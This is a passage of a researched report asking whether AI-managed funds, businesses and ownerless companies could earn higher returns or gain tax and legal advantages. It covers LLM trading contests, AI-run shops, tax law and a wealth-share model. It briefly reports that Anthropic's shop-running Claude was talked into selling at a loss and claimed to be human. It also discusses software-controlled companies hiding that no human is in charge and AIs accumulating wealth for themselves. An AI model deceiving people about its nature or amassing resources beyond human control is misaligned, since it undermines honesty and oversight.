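An exempt owner can also outbid taxed ones for a company. If a company earns $1 million before tax and every buyer wants a 10% return, an exempt buyer can pay $10 million, while one who loses 35% of the profit to tax can pay only $6.5 million. Exempt owners could take over an industry this way without cutting product prices, but they would need enough money to buy it. The 1950 law removed most of this advantage by taxing the company's profit no matter who owns it.

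### How many universities were involved?

Few universities owned such companies. *Federal Income Taxation of Unrelated Business Income and Feeder Company Income* (VandeVere, 1967) reports a 1965 survey of 352 American colleges, of which 192 replied. Of the 187 that answered the question, only seven had received income from such a company before 1950. Twelve had done so since 1960, so the tax hadn't ended the practice. Only four colleges said the law had affected their plans for such companies.

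The survey counts colleges rather than the value of their holdings, and a few colleges had large holdings. New York University also acquired a leather company, a china maker and a manufacturer of piston rings. According to one congressman, the university admitted that its businesses would have owed $1.5 million a year in tax without the exemption. Colleges with something to hide may also have been less likely to reply to the survey.

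In 1950, the colleges estimated that at most $10 million a year of their income would be taxable. They based this on endowments of about $2 billion earning 5%, with no more than a tenth of that income coming from the kinds of business Congress wanted to tax. The Treasury Secretary conceded that the current loss of revenue wasn't large, but warned that it could reach $100 million a year.

The tax on unrelated business income raised $37 in its first year, according to Sharpe. In 1995 it raised $294 million from charities and other exempt organisations. At a 35% rate, that implies about $840 million in taxable profit, or roughly 0.1% of American corporate profits. The true amount was larger, because the figure leaves out separately incorporated companies and many organisations didn't report all their business income.

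## Do AI-managed funds and businesses earn higher returns?

AI could raise an owner's return by trading better, running businesses better, or getting shares in fast-growing private AI companies early. Public tests have shown no reliable trading advantage so far, and AI agents have run only a few small shops, with weak results. Early investors in AI companies have earned very high returns, but they got their shares through money and connections, which an AI-managed entity doesn't automatically have.

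### Live trading contests

Most of the recent evidence on trading concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days, in a contest called Alpha Arena. ChatGPT lost 63% of its money, and Gemini, Grok and Claude lost between 31% and 57%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Two Chinese models made money, with Qwen gaining 22% and DeepSeek 5%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The six accounts together lost 28%. The rules allowed leverage of up to 20 times, so large gains and losses were likely whatever the models' skill.

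Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology stocks for two weeks under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together the accounts lost about a third of their money. Many of the models traded too often. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in the best-performing account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. If each trade moved a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, 1,418 trades would use up 14% of the account, and 158 trades less than 2%.

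Results were less extreme in a newer contest, reported in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Models that did well on reasoning and coding tests weren't necessarily better traders.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models and found that the median model made a profit in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. A profitable model can still earn less than an investor who buys and holds the market. Most models struggled to beat that buy-and-hold return in *StockBench* (2025), which simulated several months of stock trading.

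*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports more favourable results from live tests on stocks and cryptocurrencies, in which AI agents often beat buying and holding. But the results varied widely. One type of agent gained 22% on Tesla shares with a Gemini model and lost 39% with GPT-4.1.

### A more careful test

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 simulated trading periods covering the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The models chose among 56 large American companies after every fifth trading day, and the simulation charged realistic trading costs.

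Wang then separated each run's excess return from what the run earned by holding shares in general, or by favouring small companies, growth companies or recent winners. No run had a statistically significant excess return. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random company from the same industry. The models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill, which Wang could not distinguish from chance. A simple rule that followed market trends made more money than any of the models.

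This doesn't rule out a small advantage, because a year of daily returns is too little data to detect one. Wang also used small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones might do better. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reports that better mathematical ability could make newer models useful in investment research, which is a more modest job than managing a whole fund.

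### Models that already know the prices

Investors usually test a strategy by simulating how it would have performed in the past. This works badly for a language model because its training data may describe what happened next. For example, a model tested on trading in March 2020 may have been trained on reports of that month's crash.

Wang tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could have been due to chance. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that models can reproduce old S&P 500 prices exactly.

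The test's own data can also leak future information. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he allowed it to trade only after each headline had appeared, it lost 0.07% per trade. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on them before they were published.

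Testing a model on today's largest companies has a similar effect. Wang's 56 companies, held in equal amounts, gained 40% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17%. The list contained companies that later stayed large, so a model could have appeared skilled that year just by spreading its money across them.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of LLM trading systems. None fully dealt with the timing of information, what the model had memorised, the choice of assets, trading costs, or the selection of favourable settings. One system, FinMem, used whichever risk setting had earned the most during the test itself. When other researchers reproduced another system, TradingAgents, trading costs roughly halved its Sharpe ratio, from 0.43 to 0.22. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the models' excess return in an earlier evaluation,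 FINSABER, disappeared after correcting for memorised prices and the omission of failed companies.

### How long does it take to recognise skill?

Suppose an investor truly beats the market by $a$ percentage points a year, and its yearly lead varies around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. For the average lead to stand two standard errors above zero takes about

$$T=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{a}\right)^2$$

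years. If $\sigma$ is 10, a five-point advantage takes 16 years to confirm and a two-point advantage takes 100. The trading contests lasted between two and six weeks. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

Among ten equally unskilled traders, the best will finish about 1.5 standard deviations above the average purely by luck. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

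Few funds that let AI choose their investments have long public records. The American exchange-traded fund AIEQ began picking shares with IBM's Watson software in 2017 and trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years. That software was much weaker than current models. The Medallion fund, which trades by computer, has earned very high returns since 1988, but only while managing about $10 billion or less.

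The hedge fund Situational Awareness shows that even a very high return can be misleading. Humans, led by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, run the fund, but they use Claude for research and bet heavily on AI companies. The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. After that loss, an investor who joined at the end of June would have needed a 186% gain to recover.

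Borrowing caused much of the damage. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund's leverage reached as much as four times its capital, and that lenders' demands for cash forced it to sell most of its listed shares. *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) uses the Kelly rule to show that the earlier gain was a bad sign. If the fund's portfolio returned 40 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 50%, the best leverage would be 1.6 times. The fund could then expect to compound at no more than about 17% in six months. Brown calculates that a six-month gain of 439% would occur less than once a century for a fund with that advantage and the right leverage.

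### Shops run by AI agents

Running businesses better could shift ownership further than trading better, but the public experiments with AI-run businesses are tiny. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be human.

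For the next phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper web search, stock records, a customer database and a second AI agent as its chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable, although the agent could still be manipulated and still had legal trouble. The amounts were small. *Project Vend*, AllMind's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that at one point the business had made $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

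In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. An AI agent named Luna chose the products and set the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000* reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and made staffing mistakes on the opening weekend. Early on, the shop had taken in only $2,000. Its founders thought Luna could do each task of running a shop but lacked some strategic ability needed to make a profit.

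That is far below what an ordinary investor would want. If rent and wages cost $200,000 a year and goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need yearly sales of $414,000 to earn 7% on its $100,000.

By June, Andon Labs was also running cafés. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that these businesses have no human decision-makers. Luna interviewed and hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna also told Sherwood News that advisers at Andon Labs help with some tasks, so people are still involved in the business.

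These results may soon be out of date. Anthropic's shop went from losses to profit within a year as the models and tools improved. But a profitable office shop is weak evidence that AI could manage a large company better than its current managers. A good test would compare similar businesses under human and AI management for several years, and include the cost of the models and the engineers who support them.

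### Early shares in AI companies

After its crash, Situational Awareness still owned a $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Brown. Lenders wouldn't accept these hard-to-sell private shares as collateral, so they couldn't force the fund to give them up. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) reports that about 30% of the fund was in private companies after Anthropic's initial public offering.

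Private companies choose who may invest in them. The fund Situational Awareness started with about $225 million from well-connected backers, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. An AI-managed fund without such contacts could analyse a startup perfectly and still be unable to buy any shares. A fund owned by an AI company would be in a much better position to invest.

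If an owner keeps 5% of its wealth in private AI companies that return 30% a year, and the rest earns the market's 7%, its total return is 8.15%. That is 1.15 percentage points above the market, about as much as a tax exemption is worth. But the 30% has to be an average that counts the startups that fail, and few investors can pick winners that well. Once a successful company lists its shares, everyone can buy them at the same price, so the owner has to keep finding new private investments to stay ahead of the market.

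### Can an advantage last once rivals buy the same models?

A trading advantage shrinks as other investors copy it, and they can all rent the same commercial models. Competition already quickly erodes the advantage of trading on public news. In Wang's data for 2026, traders had no measurable price movement left to exploit an hour after a headline appeared.

Businesses can also lose their gains from AI when rivals adopt it. Suppose a company spends $90 making goods that it sells for $100, and AI lowers the cost to $85. Its profit rises from $10 to $15. If its rivals adopt the same AI and competition pushes the price down to $95, its profit returns to $10 and customers get the $5 saving.

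The advantage lasts only if the owner has something its rivals can't buy, which might be private data. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor that the agents in public contests should do better inside a leading hedge fund, which would have its own research and could trade on better terms.

Computing power is another advantage of size. Situational Awareness was spending $18 million a year on Claude by late November, according to Duprey. That is less than 0.1% of the $20 billion or more that it managed at its peak, but it would be 18% of a $100 million fund. Large owners can therefore afford far more AI research per dollar of fees, much as large endowments can hire more specialists, but the research raises their returns only if it leads them to investments worth buying.

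An AI company could also use an unreleased model to invest. If the model added five percentage points to the company's annual return and rivals caught up after six months, the company would make a one-time extra gain of about 2.5%. Its ownership share would keep rising only if it stayed ahead with each new model and its strategies still worked as it invested more money.

Anyone with a successful system also has a reason to hide it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, predicts that AI trading strategies will work for some time before the public hears about them. The poor results of public contests are therefore only weak evidence about the best private systems.

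### How index funds gained votes without beating the market

AI-managed funds could attract a lot of money by charging less, even if they earn no excess return. Index funds have already done this. They buy all the shares in a market index, so they don't need to pay people to choose among them. If an index fund charges 0.05% a year and a stock-picking fund charges 0.65%, a client who switches to the index fund gains 0.6 percentage points a year, even if both funds earn the same return before fees.

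*The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) reports that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, nearly quadrupled their combined stake in S&P 500 companies over two decades. That implies their holdings grew at least 6 or 7 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. A fee saving of 0.6 percentage points a year would have made the same money only about 13% larger after 20 years. The rest of the growth came mostly from new client money. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three managers had captured the overwhelming majority of inflows into the industry over the previous decade.

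BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies in 2019. In a summary for ProMarket, Bebchuk and Hirst projected that this share could reach about 34% within ten years and 41% within twenty if past trends continued. That would put it at about 31% in 2026. Pass-through voting, which lets clients direct the votes on their own shares, could keep the managers' influence below these levels.

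The clients remain the beneficial owners. If an AI-managed fund could do a stock-picking firm's job for half a percentage point less in fees, it could win clients in the same way, and an AI might then decide how to vote on a company's directors.

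## Do tax and company law favour AI-managed entities?

Being managed by an AI does not exempt an entity from tax in the United States. Federal tax depends on an entity's legal form and purpose, so an ordinary corporation owes 21% of its taxable profit whether a person or an AI runs it. Any advantage is indirect. Taxes fall more heavily on wages than on machines and software, and an entity with no heirs or living expenses could avoid estate tax and reinvest all its income. Ordinary companies and foundations already have most of these advantages.

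Several AI companies pay little or no tax, for other reasons. Ramzanali (2026) explains in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. They can also carry their losses forward to reduce the tax on later profits. Ramzanali also cites low federal tax rates at profitable technology companies: 7.9% at Alphabet, 3.6% at Meta, 2.4% at Microsoft and 1.4% at Amazon. One reason is that these companies, like any other profitable company, can deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

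### Taxes on workers and machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that taxes took 25.5% of what American employers spent on labour in the 2010s. This reflects a 15.3% payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10%, and the lower value workers place on benefits such as health insurance, about 65 cents on the dollar. The figure rises to 33.5% if it includes the public benefits people lose when they find work. Taxes took about 20% of the return on equipment and software in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax act.

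In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4%, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% rise in consumption. If Congress left existing taxes alone, the best addition in the model would be a tax of about 10% on machines that take over work people still do relatively well. That would raise employment by 1.1% and slightly reduce output.

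These results assume that savers respond to taxes about as much as workers do. The economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick questioned this assumption in comments published with the paper. Investors can move their money abroad, and if a tax drives away a lot of capital, the best rate is lower. Katz also doubted that tax officials could tell which machines displace workers and which make them more productive.

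In 2025 Congress made the immediate write-off permanent. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it covers most equipment with a useful life of 20 years or less, and some software. The table gives estimates for corporate investments from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Each figure is the share of a new investment's pre-tax return that is paid in tax over the investment's life, including tax on shareholders and lenders. A negative rate means the tax system subsidises the investment.

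| Investment | Before the 2025 act | After the act | After, with shareholders' money only | After, with borrowed money only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Staff training | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −30.3% | −146.4% |
| Commercial buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

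A company that buys a $100 machine and deducts the full price saves $21 in tax straight away. The government has in effect paid 21% of the price, and it later collects 21% of what the machine earns, so the company owes no tax overall on an ordinary return. If the company borrows the money, it also deducts the interest, which pushes its effective tax rate below zero.

Companies can deduct staff training costs immediately, as they can software costs, so the table shows the same rate for both. They can also deduct wages immediately. This weakens the argument in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin, 2025) that the tax code favours buying machines over training the people who will operate them. The remaining tax difference is the payroll and income tax on workers' pay.

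The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that capital isn't undertaxed, because the top federal rates on labour and capital are both about 40% and most of the apparent gap comes from accounting timing. The 40% figure is right for profits paid out to a top-bracket household, since 21% corporate tax and then 23.8% tax on the remainder come to 39.8%. But taxable accounts hold only about a quarter of American stock, and timing matters because a deduction today is worth more than the same deduction in ten years.

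### Replacing one worker

Suppose a company pays an office worker $60,000 a year, plus $4,590 in payroll tax. The worker pays another $4,590 in payroll tax and about $6,000 in income tax, and keeps $49,410. A machine that could do the same job costs $250,000 and lasts five years, and investors want a 7% return after company tax.

| Option | Cost to the company per year |
|---|---|
| Worker, with current taxes | $64,590 |
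| Machine, with the deduction spread over five years | $63,890 |
| Machine, with an immediate write-off | $60,970 |
| Worker, with no tax on wages and the same take-home pay | $49,410 |

The company buys the machine and gains about $3,600 a year before tax. Without taxes on wages, it would have kept the worker, who would then have cost $11,560 less than the machine. The write-off matters much less than the taxes on wages, because the machine would have been slightly cheaper than the worker even without the write-off.

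The government loses $15,180 a year in taxes on the worker's pay, at least until the worker finds another job, and collects only about $760 on the company's extra profit. Automation also shifts income towards more lightly taxed capital in the European Union, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026).

### Who gains from the lighter tax on machines?

Every company gets the same write-off, so an AI-managed company gains on its rivals only until they automate as much as it has.

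An AI-managed fund also avoids payroll tax on the managers it doesn't employ, but this saves very little. If a $1 billion fund would otherwise pay ten managers $500,000 a year each, the employer's share of their payroll tax would be under $200,000, or less than 0.02% of the fund's assets. Not paying their salaries would save another 0.5%, though the fund would have to spend part of that on computing.

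The write-off could matter more to a business that never pays dividends. If it spends all its cash on new equipment, it has no taxable profit. With a 10% return before tax, it can grow by 10% a year, compared with 7.9% if it could deduct only the wear on its machines. It owes the tax when it stops investing and pays the money out, so part of the company's value in effect belongs to the government, as with a traditional retirement account.

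An AI-managed business might be unusually willing to reinvest everything for decades, but a human-run business can do the same. A fund that buys existing shares gets no write-off for the purchase.

### Can a company exist without owners?

Most companies are ultimately owned by people who can take out the money or replace the managers. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could control a company with no owners.

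Bayern's argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a legal person that can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. If a founder writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and then leaves, the program controls the company even though it isn't a legal person itself.

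Many states would dissolve an LLC that has no members. Under a uniform law that a number of them have adopted, this happens after 90 days unless the LLC gains a new member. Bayern proposes using two LLCs to avoid this. The founder makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both, so each always has a member.

Some critics expect courts to block these arrangements anyway, either because they are so far from what lawmakers had in mind or because judges will fear robots taking over. Bayern (2019) rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern sees little difference between an ownerless company and one whose thousands of members are powerless because they can act only unanimously. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive state would probably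 be enough. These arguments rest on the wording of statutes, which a court that disliked the result might still read differently.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepts that companies run by software with no human in charge are possible, and considers them dangerous. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* argues that they would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is most useful. A company would also give the software a legal identity, so it could trade and build wealth without anyone knowing that no human was in charge.

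LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this. They often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another state or country if the rules change. American states also compete for registrations, as they did for perpetual trusts. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their beneficial owners, which made it harder to find out who controls them.

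### Laws against AI personhood

Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee has also passed one. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood.

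These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company. The Oklahoma bill protects the status of any corporation or other legal entity that the law recognised before 1 November 2026, according to BillTrack50. A state could treat a program-controlled LLC as disguised AI personhood, but it would first have to find out that a program controls it.

Missouri's House Bill 1462 goes further and would bar AI from owning property and from corporate roles, Fox News reports. The bill would stop a company from naming an AI as its manager, but stopping a human director from approving whatever an AI recommends would be much harder.

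### What would an entity without heirs save?

An ownerless company would never pay estate tax, and nobody would spend its money on houses or school fees. The table compares it with other owners of the portfolio used earlier, American shares that return 7% a year. Each owner sells shares only to cover spending, and the figures leave out running costs and capital gains tax on those sales.

| Owner | Tax drag (points a year) | Payout | Growth |
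|---|---|---|---|
| Family that pays 40% estate tax every 30 years | 2.1 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Family that avoids estate tax | 0.4 | 2% | 4.6% |
| Private foundation | 0.1 | 5% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary holding company that pays no dividends | 0.2 | 0% | 6.8% |
| Ownerless company taxed as a corporation | 0.2 | 0% | 6.8% |

The ownerless company grows 2.2 percentage points a year faster than the family that avoids estate tax, and two of those points come from the company spending nothing. Its tax drag is low because a corporation can generally deduct half the dividends it receives from other American companies. If it sold everything after 30 years and paid 21% tax on the gain, the drag would rise to about 0.7 points a year.

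The ordinary holding company grows just as fast. When one of its shareholders dies, the heirs may have to sell shares to pay estate tax, but the company doesn't lose any money. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, went more than half a century without paying a dividend. Berkshire's shareholders own the gains and can sell their shares to spend them, whereas nobody has a stake in the ownerless company to sell.

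Tax law doesn't clearly cover a company with no owners. By default, an LLC's members pay the tax on its profits, so an LLC without members would probably have to choose to be taxed as a corporation. Companies that hoard profits to spare their shareholders income tax also face a 20% tax, but it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a company with no shareholders. Even if a court did, taxes would lower the company's return by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, because neither tax applies to gains on shares the company hasn't sold.

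### The OpenAI Foundation

A very large charity already controls an AI company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new for-profit company. That stake was worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. This is nearly twice Harvard's endowment today. The percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to other investors, but the foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

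Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity rather than a private foundation, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* It therefore doesn't pay the 1.39% tax on private foundations' investment income. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it is also exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a $130 billion stake. The company beneath it will owe ordinary corporate tax once it has taxable profits.

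As a private foundation, it could also generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, counting those held by insiders, so it would probably have to sell part of its stake.

The foundation plans to give away $25 billion, about 19% of the original value of its shares, or roughly 2% a year if spread over ten years. If the shares returned 7% a year, the foundation would still grow by about 5% a year, compared with 2% under the payout rule for private foundations.

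People run the foundation, so it isn't an AI-managed entity. But it shows that existing kinds of legal person already allow an owner with no heirs, no tax on its gains and no required payout. The Chronicle cites critics who worry more about the foundation's independence, because its board is almost the same as the company's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants.

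Anthropic separated control from wealth when it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds special shares that let it elect company directors but give it no claim on profits, so it has no wealth that could compound.

### Proposals to tax AI

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI companies, mostly to raise money for displaced workers. None of the bills described here had become law by early December.

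Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and that the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

A token tax would barely slow the growth of a large AI-managed fund. The fund Situational Awareness was spending less than 0.1% of its peak assets a year on Claude, so a 10% tax on that spending would have cost it less than 0.01% of those assets a year. The tax would have a much larger effect on a business that uses a lot of AI and has little capital.

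Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to stop AI data centres from writing off the full cost of their equipment immediately. The Tax Foundation estimates that such a change would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. In the example of the office worker, losing the write-off raised the machine's yearly cost by about 5%. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* that Wyden would also add a separate tax on data centres. These measures would raise the cost of AI for everyone who uses it, whether or not AI manages their business.

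Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in shares instead of cash. Companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts would give the federal government equity equal to 50% of their outstanding ownership interests, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. If the government ended up with half of each company, the existing owners would lose as much as they could gain if their wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's for 35 years. But the tax would apply only to companies that sell AI, so an investment fund that uses AI to pick shares would probably owe nothing.

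Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI use can't both slow automation and raise a lot of money, because the more it reduces AI use, the less there is to tax. A tax on computing power would also raise less as training became more efficient. Taxing windfall profits wouldn't discourage AI use, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away. They would rather tax capital income in general more effectively.

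There is also an argument for slowing automation itself. The review *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who point out that a company that lays off workers ignores the sales other companies lose when those workers spend less. A tax on automation would make the company take those lost sales into account.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax AI services sold to consumers but not AI that businesses use to produce other things, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. They add that taxing the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate may eventually become desirable. Unlike a token tax, this second tax would apply to a fund that used little computing power but kept everything it earned.

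## What would happen to ownership if AI-managed entities kept an advantage?

AI-managed entities could keep an advantage for decades without gaining a larger share of wealth, because other people's new savings could offset it. If AI replaced most human labour, much of that saving might stop. Even a small advantage would then raise an owner's share, though usually over several generations.

### How long would it take to own half?

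The table applies the share formula to a group of AI-managed entities that starts with 0.1%, 1% or 10% of all wealth and has a constant growth differential. It shows the results first if other people add no new savings, then if they add savings equal to 2% of all wealth a year.

| Growth differential (points a year) | New savings by others | Years from 0.1% to half | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half |
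|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 345 | 230 | 110 |
| 2 | 2% | never | never | never |
| 5 | none | 138 | 92 | 44 |
| 5 | 2% | 267 | 190 | 107 |
| 10 | none | 69 | 46 | 22 |
| 10 | 2% | 90 | 61 | 31 |

With new savings at 2%, a two-point lead slows the decline in an owner's share but never reverses it. An owner who starts with 1% would still have 0.98% after a century.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Public tests haven't shown that AI-managed funds have even a two-percentage-point lead. The Medallion fund had a much larger lead, but only by staying small. One percent of American household wealth is about $1.8 trillion, a little less than the value of Norway's oil fund.

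### Why new savings might stop

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes an economy in which the rows without new savings could apply.

Trammell and Patel first argue that the need for labour limits how much fortunes grow today. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners accumulate capital, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel think that this effect has usually corrected inequality in the past, and that Piketty was therefore wrong to expect accumulation alone to have widened it.

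If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, owners could keep adding machines without running out of people to operate them. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owned the machines.

Much of the saving that dilutes old fortunes comes from wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had and how much of it they passed on. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to give their workers better equipment.

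New companies dilute old fortunes too, because founders and early employees receive many of the shares. Trammell and Patel expect this dilution to end when AI does the founders' work, since the gains would go to the AI's owners.

After that, income inequality would settle at a high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and avoided large losses. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The American figure before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. But Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because richer people tend to save more and earn higher returns.

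High returns would make differences in saving matter more. Suppose one owner reinvests its whole return while everyone else spends a fifth of theirs. At a 5% return, the saver's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, and it takes 460 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. At a 30% return, the saver's wealth grows six points a year faster, and the same rise takes 77 years.

### How strong is the evidence for unequal returns?

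Trammell and Patel point out that the share of American corporate capital held by private firms, which ordinary savers can't easily buy, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the rise partly to technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to study a firm with such assets closely, while small investors will pay less for shares they can't assess.

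By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. In a conversation that Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell noted that public companies still made up well over 80% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. Trammell expected the leading AI companies to go public soon, and thought it would probably keep getting easier for small savers to own a piece of everything.

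Their other main evidence is Piketty's finding that large university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010. This is weak support for a permanent advantage because Harvard's lead over the market disappeared after 2004.

Trammell and Patel also expect charitable trusts and foundations to gain share, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel argue that this will hardly matter if returns are many times higher. A foundation that earned 30% and paid out 5% would grow by 25% a year. But it would still grow five points more slowly than an owner who earned the same return and spent nothing, which is the same gap as now. Its share would rise only if other owners spent more than 5% of their wealth a year, which they might do with such high incomes.

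They conclude that the largest future owners will be those who start out richest, save the most, take about as much risk as the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

### Would AI management itself be an advantage?

Being managed by AI isn't on that list. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. If they are right, an AI-managed fund would have no advantage over a family that followed the same advice.

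They allow for early exceptions, such as a trading firm whose years of private data might help it get more from the same AI than a newcomer would, but they expect such knowledge to become outdated. A lead of five percentage points a year that lasted ten years would raise an owner's share from 1% to 1.6%, ignoring new savings, and the share would then stop rising.

Richer owners could still have an advantage because the same percentage fee buys them more advice, but they would have it whether people or AI managed their money.

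Patience might be a more durable advantage for an AI manager. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person to one. A trust whose AI manager could never be talked into spending the principal would avoid the main way families lose their fortunes, even if its returns were ordinary.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the assumption of equal returns. Kulveit expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital that people can't easily identify or buy through an index. Kulveit thinks AIs would understand these assets better than people do, and that the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero. The share would fall that far only if AIs invested for themselves, since an AI that gave its human clients the same information would pass the advantage on to them.

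### Would human labour really stop mattering?

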